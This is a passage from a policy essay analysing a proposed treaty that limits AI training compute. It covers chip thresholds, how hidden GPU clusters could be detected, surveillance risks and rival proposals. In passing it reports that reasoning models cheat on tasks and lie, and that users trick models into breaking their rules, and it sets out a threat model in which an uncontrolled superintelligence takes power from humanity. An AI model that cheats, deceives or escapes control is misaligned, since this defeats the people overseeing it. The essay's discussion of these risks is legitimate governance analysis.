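AI agents make the problem harder. When Scher and colleagues were writing, it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence much through their own research. They warned that once models could, governments would need more invasive measures to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. One of Lifland's colleagues thinks such models could arrive by May. If open-weight models reach that level before a treaty takes effect, a person at home could have a downloaded model do the forbidden research, so the freedom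 to run old models would conflict with the ban.

### If nobody can control the system

The treaty has no exemption for good intentions. If someone exceeds the training limits without permission, its definitions tell governments to assume that the project aims at superintelligence, whatever its founders say. The reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody could build a superintelligence with methods like today's, perhaps soon.
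2. Nobody knows how to give such a system reliable goals or keep it under control.
3. A superintelligence outside human control would probably kill everyone or take power from them permanently.
4. A kind builder's system would therefore be as deadly as a cruel builder's.
5. So a government should stop every project that might succeed, whoever runs it.

If the first three steps are right, AI controlled by Goertzel's million owners is no safer than AI controlled by one chief executive. The argument also avoids the problem raised by OpenAI's history, because officials would never have to decide whether a founder was sincere.

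The second step needs the most support. Scher and colleagues point out that engineers can't read a model's goals from its weights, that users can still trick models into breaking their makers' rules, and that reasoning models cheat on tasks and lie despite efforts to prevent it. This is good evidence that current control is poor, but it doesn't show that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, and they don't try to prove that. They say only that success is "far from guaranteed", and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

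That weaker claim changes the argument, because some builders could then be safer than others. Suppose a careful laboratory would lose control of its superintelligence with a probability of 10% and a careless one with a probability of 50%. A government that finds 10% intolerable would still stop both, so the case against exceptions holds even if the second step is quite doubtful. It fails only for someone who thinks the safest builder's risk is low enough to accept.

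Such a person should want to license builders who can show they know how to control their systems. Licensing would do little for home projects. An amateur may have better motives than a large company, but would still need a security team and a way to test for deception.

The first step matters more to small developers, because it limits which projects the argument covers. A student's model trained with 10^20 FLOP can't become a superintelligence if building one with today's methods takes a million times more computing. The argument therefore gives no reason to stop the student, and the treaty wouldn't, because it exempts projects based on size, though not on motive. Someone who expects superintelligence to be decades away could reasonably favor a much larger exemption, or required reports instead of a ban.

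Goertzel's hope that a superintelligence would be naturally compassionate is an alternative to the third step. If he were right, it would matter just as little who built the superintelligence, and the treaty would be unnecessary.

People who think a superintelligence could probably be controlled have the most reason to care who builds it, because it would obey somebody. Scher and colleagues say that an aligned superintelligence, one that did what its makers wanted, might put between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. Someone who mainly fears this could accept strict limits on the largest training runs, much as Forethought is open to central approval for them. But the 16-chip limit and the research ban would be hard to justify this way, because they mostly restrict people who are in no position to seize power.

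### Objections to the 16-chip limit

Critics who would allow larger clusters see 64 chips as a cautious limit. They note that no model trained so far has caused a catastrophe. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 2,500 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. Even if better methods cut the work tenfold, 64 H100s would need about 60 years.

MIRI's lower training threshold accounts for most of the disagreement. A 64-chip cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months, which is too soon for anyone who thinks a run of that size might be dangerous. At a threefold annual gain, a tenfold improvement takes only about two years and a hundredfold one about four. The critics' limit therefore looks reasonable if the research ban works, but neither limit will be low enough for long if the ban fails.

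The existing European and Californian thresholds are 10 and 100 times higher than the treaty's ban, as a commenter on MIRI's post about the thresholds pointed out. But those laws mostly require paperwork, which weakens the objection. Another commenter raised the harder problem that if someone could build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, no government could enforce a limit that low, so a good plan shouldn't depend on one. One H100 at full speed could perform that much computation in about 27 hours, and a gaming PC could do it in less than a month. MIRI's plan is to keep anyone from discovering such a method, and it would have few other safeguards if someone did.

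MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor reliably even at 16 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how large a hidden cluster must be before others can find it. The table combines the paper's findings with the time each cluster would need to reach the banned level.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
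| 10,000 | 3 days | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 month | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 10 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | Nothing distinctive |

Satellites can usually find large data centres, unless their owners have taken care to hide them. One researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Governments would depend on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

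A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is a much more serious problem than a laboratory with 17, since it could complete a banned training run in a month. Scher and colleagues would therefore require governments to locate clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 100 within 100 days, and the rest within two years. Governments would never have to register single chips.

### Gaming cards

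Buterin's emergency cut would exempt consumer hardware, whereas the treaty counts any chip that people can effectively repurpose for AI. It takes 48 to 160 gaming PCs to match the speed of 16 H100s. Some cards would reach the memory limit sooner, since 40 RTX 5090s have as much memory as 16 H100s. One enthusiast's machine is far below both limits, though a warehouse of gaming cards would greatly exceed them.

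Clusters above the cap would be harder to find than to define. The treaty would require governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone assembles a cluster, but not to register gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their study. Aguirre (2025) proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* and thinks the gap between consumer and AI hardware is wide enough to leave most buyers unaffected. But Aguirre also expects that as chips get faster, such limits will cover ever smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually single graphics cards.

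Volunteer networks are the hardest to deal with. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days at 40% utilisation, if somebody solved the problems of training over home connections. The treaty would ban both the network and research into how to build it. Governments could pursue any organisers, but catching the participants would require the kind of home surveillance that Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

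### The risk of authoritarian rule

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the treaty's systems for gathering AI chips in known places, monitoring training and keeping track of researchers. The treaty also lets countries use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against anyone they credibly believe is building a superintelligence.

They reply that the present course is worse, because it leads towards a superintelligence controlled by a few people with little public oversight. To limit abuse, they would keep the powers narrow, open to scrutiny and supervised by several countries. The treaty also binds governments to the same training limits as everyone else, which anyone who fears a coup should welcome. However, military data centres might get lighter inspections than others, and a secret project would be most tempting there.

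The reply is more convincing if superintelligence is close. Accepting some new surveillance to avoid superintelligence makes sense if it is three years away, but if it is thirty years away, people would live under the surveillance for decades before it prevented anything.

The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its executive council and could each veto changes to the rules. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP would need a signature from both countries' inspectors. *A Tentative Draft* would be better for small developers. It gives the council 15 members, ten of them elected, and treats a request as approved after 30 days if the regulator hasn't responded or asked for more time. Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because they think the treaty can't work without the two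 leading AI powers and can adapt faster with few decision-makers.

### Why other proposals differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four plans for an international agreement. One is MIRI's, and the closest to it is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. One of its eight authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The other two plans are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's. The table adds the cost of a run at each limit on H100s rented at $2 an hour.

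| Proposal | Ban above | Licence, monitoring or reports above | Cost of a run at the ban | Time for 16 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | $1.4 million | 5 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not given | $14 million | 50 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 5,000 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 5,000 years |

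A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any training run on Epoch AI's public list, including Grok 4. Aguirre knew when the essay appeared in March 2025 that no developer had used that much computing to train a model. The cap is meant as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and it counts the computing used to run a model as well as to train it. A second cap, of 10^20 FLOP per second, limits how fast a model can operate.

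For less extreme systems, Aguirre relies on regulation and liability. Developers would be liable for harm, even without negligence, if their AI combined high intelligence, broad abilities and autonomy. Those who could show that their system was small, weak, narrow or passive would escape this stricter liability. The caps apply to people who create or host models and exempt those who only use them. The plan would have almost no effect on hobbyists or the developers of Olmo and Apertus.

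*A Narrow Path* proposes the same ban for a different purpose. As Aguirre describes it, the plan would give all frontier development to a single international body. Its high ceiling therefore allows an official project, while private developers would need licences at levels far below that ceiling. MIRI's treaty provides for no such project until the danger has passed.

The 10^25 FLOP figure is the least firm of the four. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of an initial limit and spend most of their paper on how to enforce one, with locks in chips, registers of owners and checks on buyers. They would let an expert panel lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less computing.

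The plans disagree partly about what, besides the cap, would keep people safe. Aguirre can set the cap high because liability and regulation are supposed to deal with dangerous systems below it. Scher and colleagues don't trust anyone to recognise or control such systems, so they set the cap far below the frontier and restrict research to preserve that margin.

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would make up for a 1,000-fold difference in compute in a little over six years. Aguirre accepts that the cap may have to come down as methods improve. To keep out the same models after those six years, it would have to fall to about 10^24 FLOP, and a nonprofit repeating the training of Olmo 3.1 would then exceed it.
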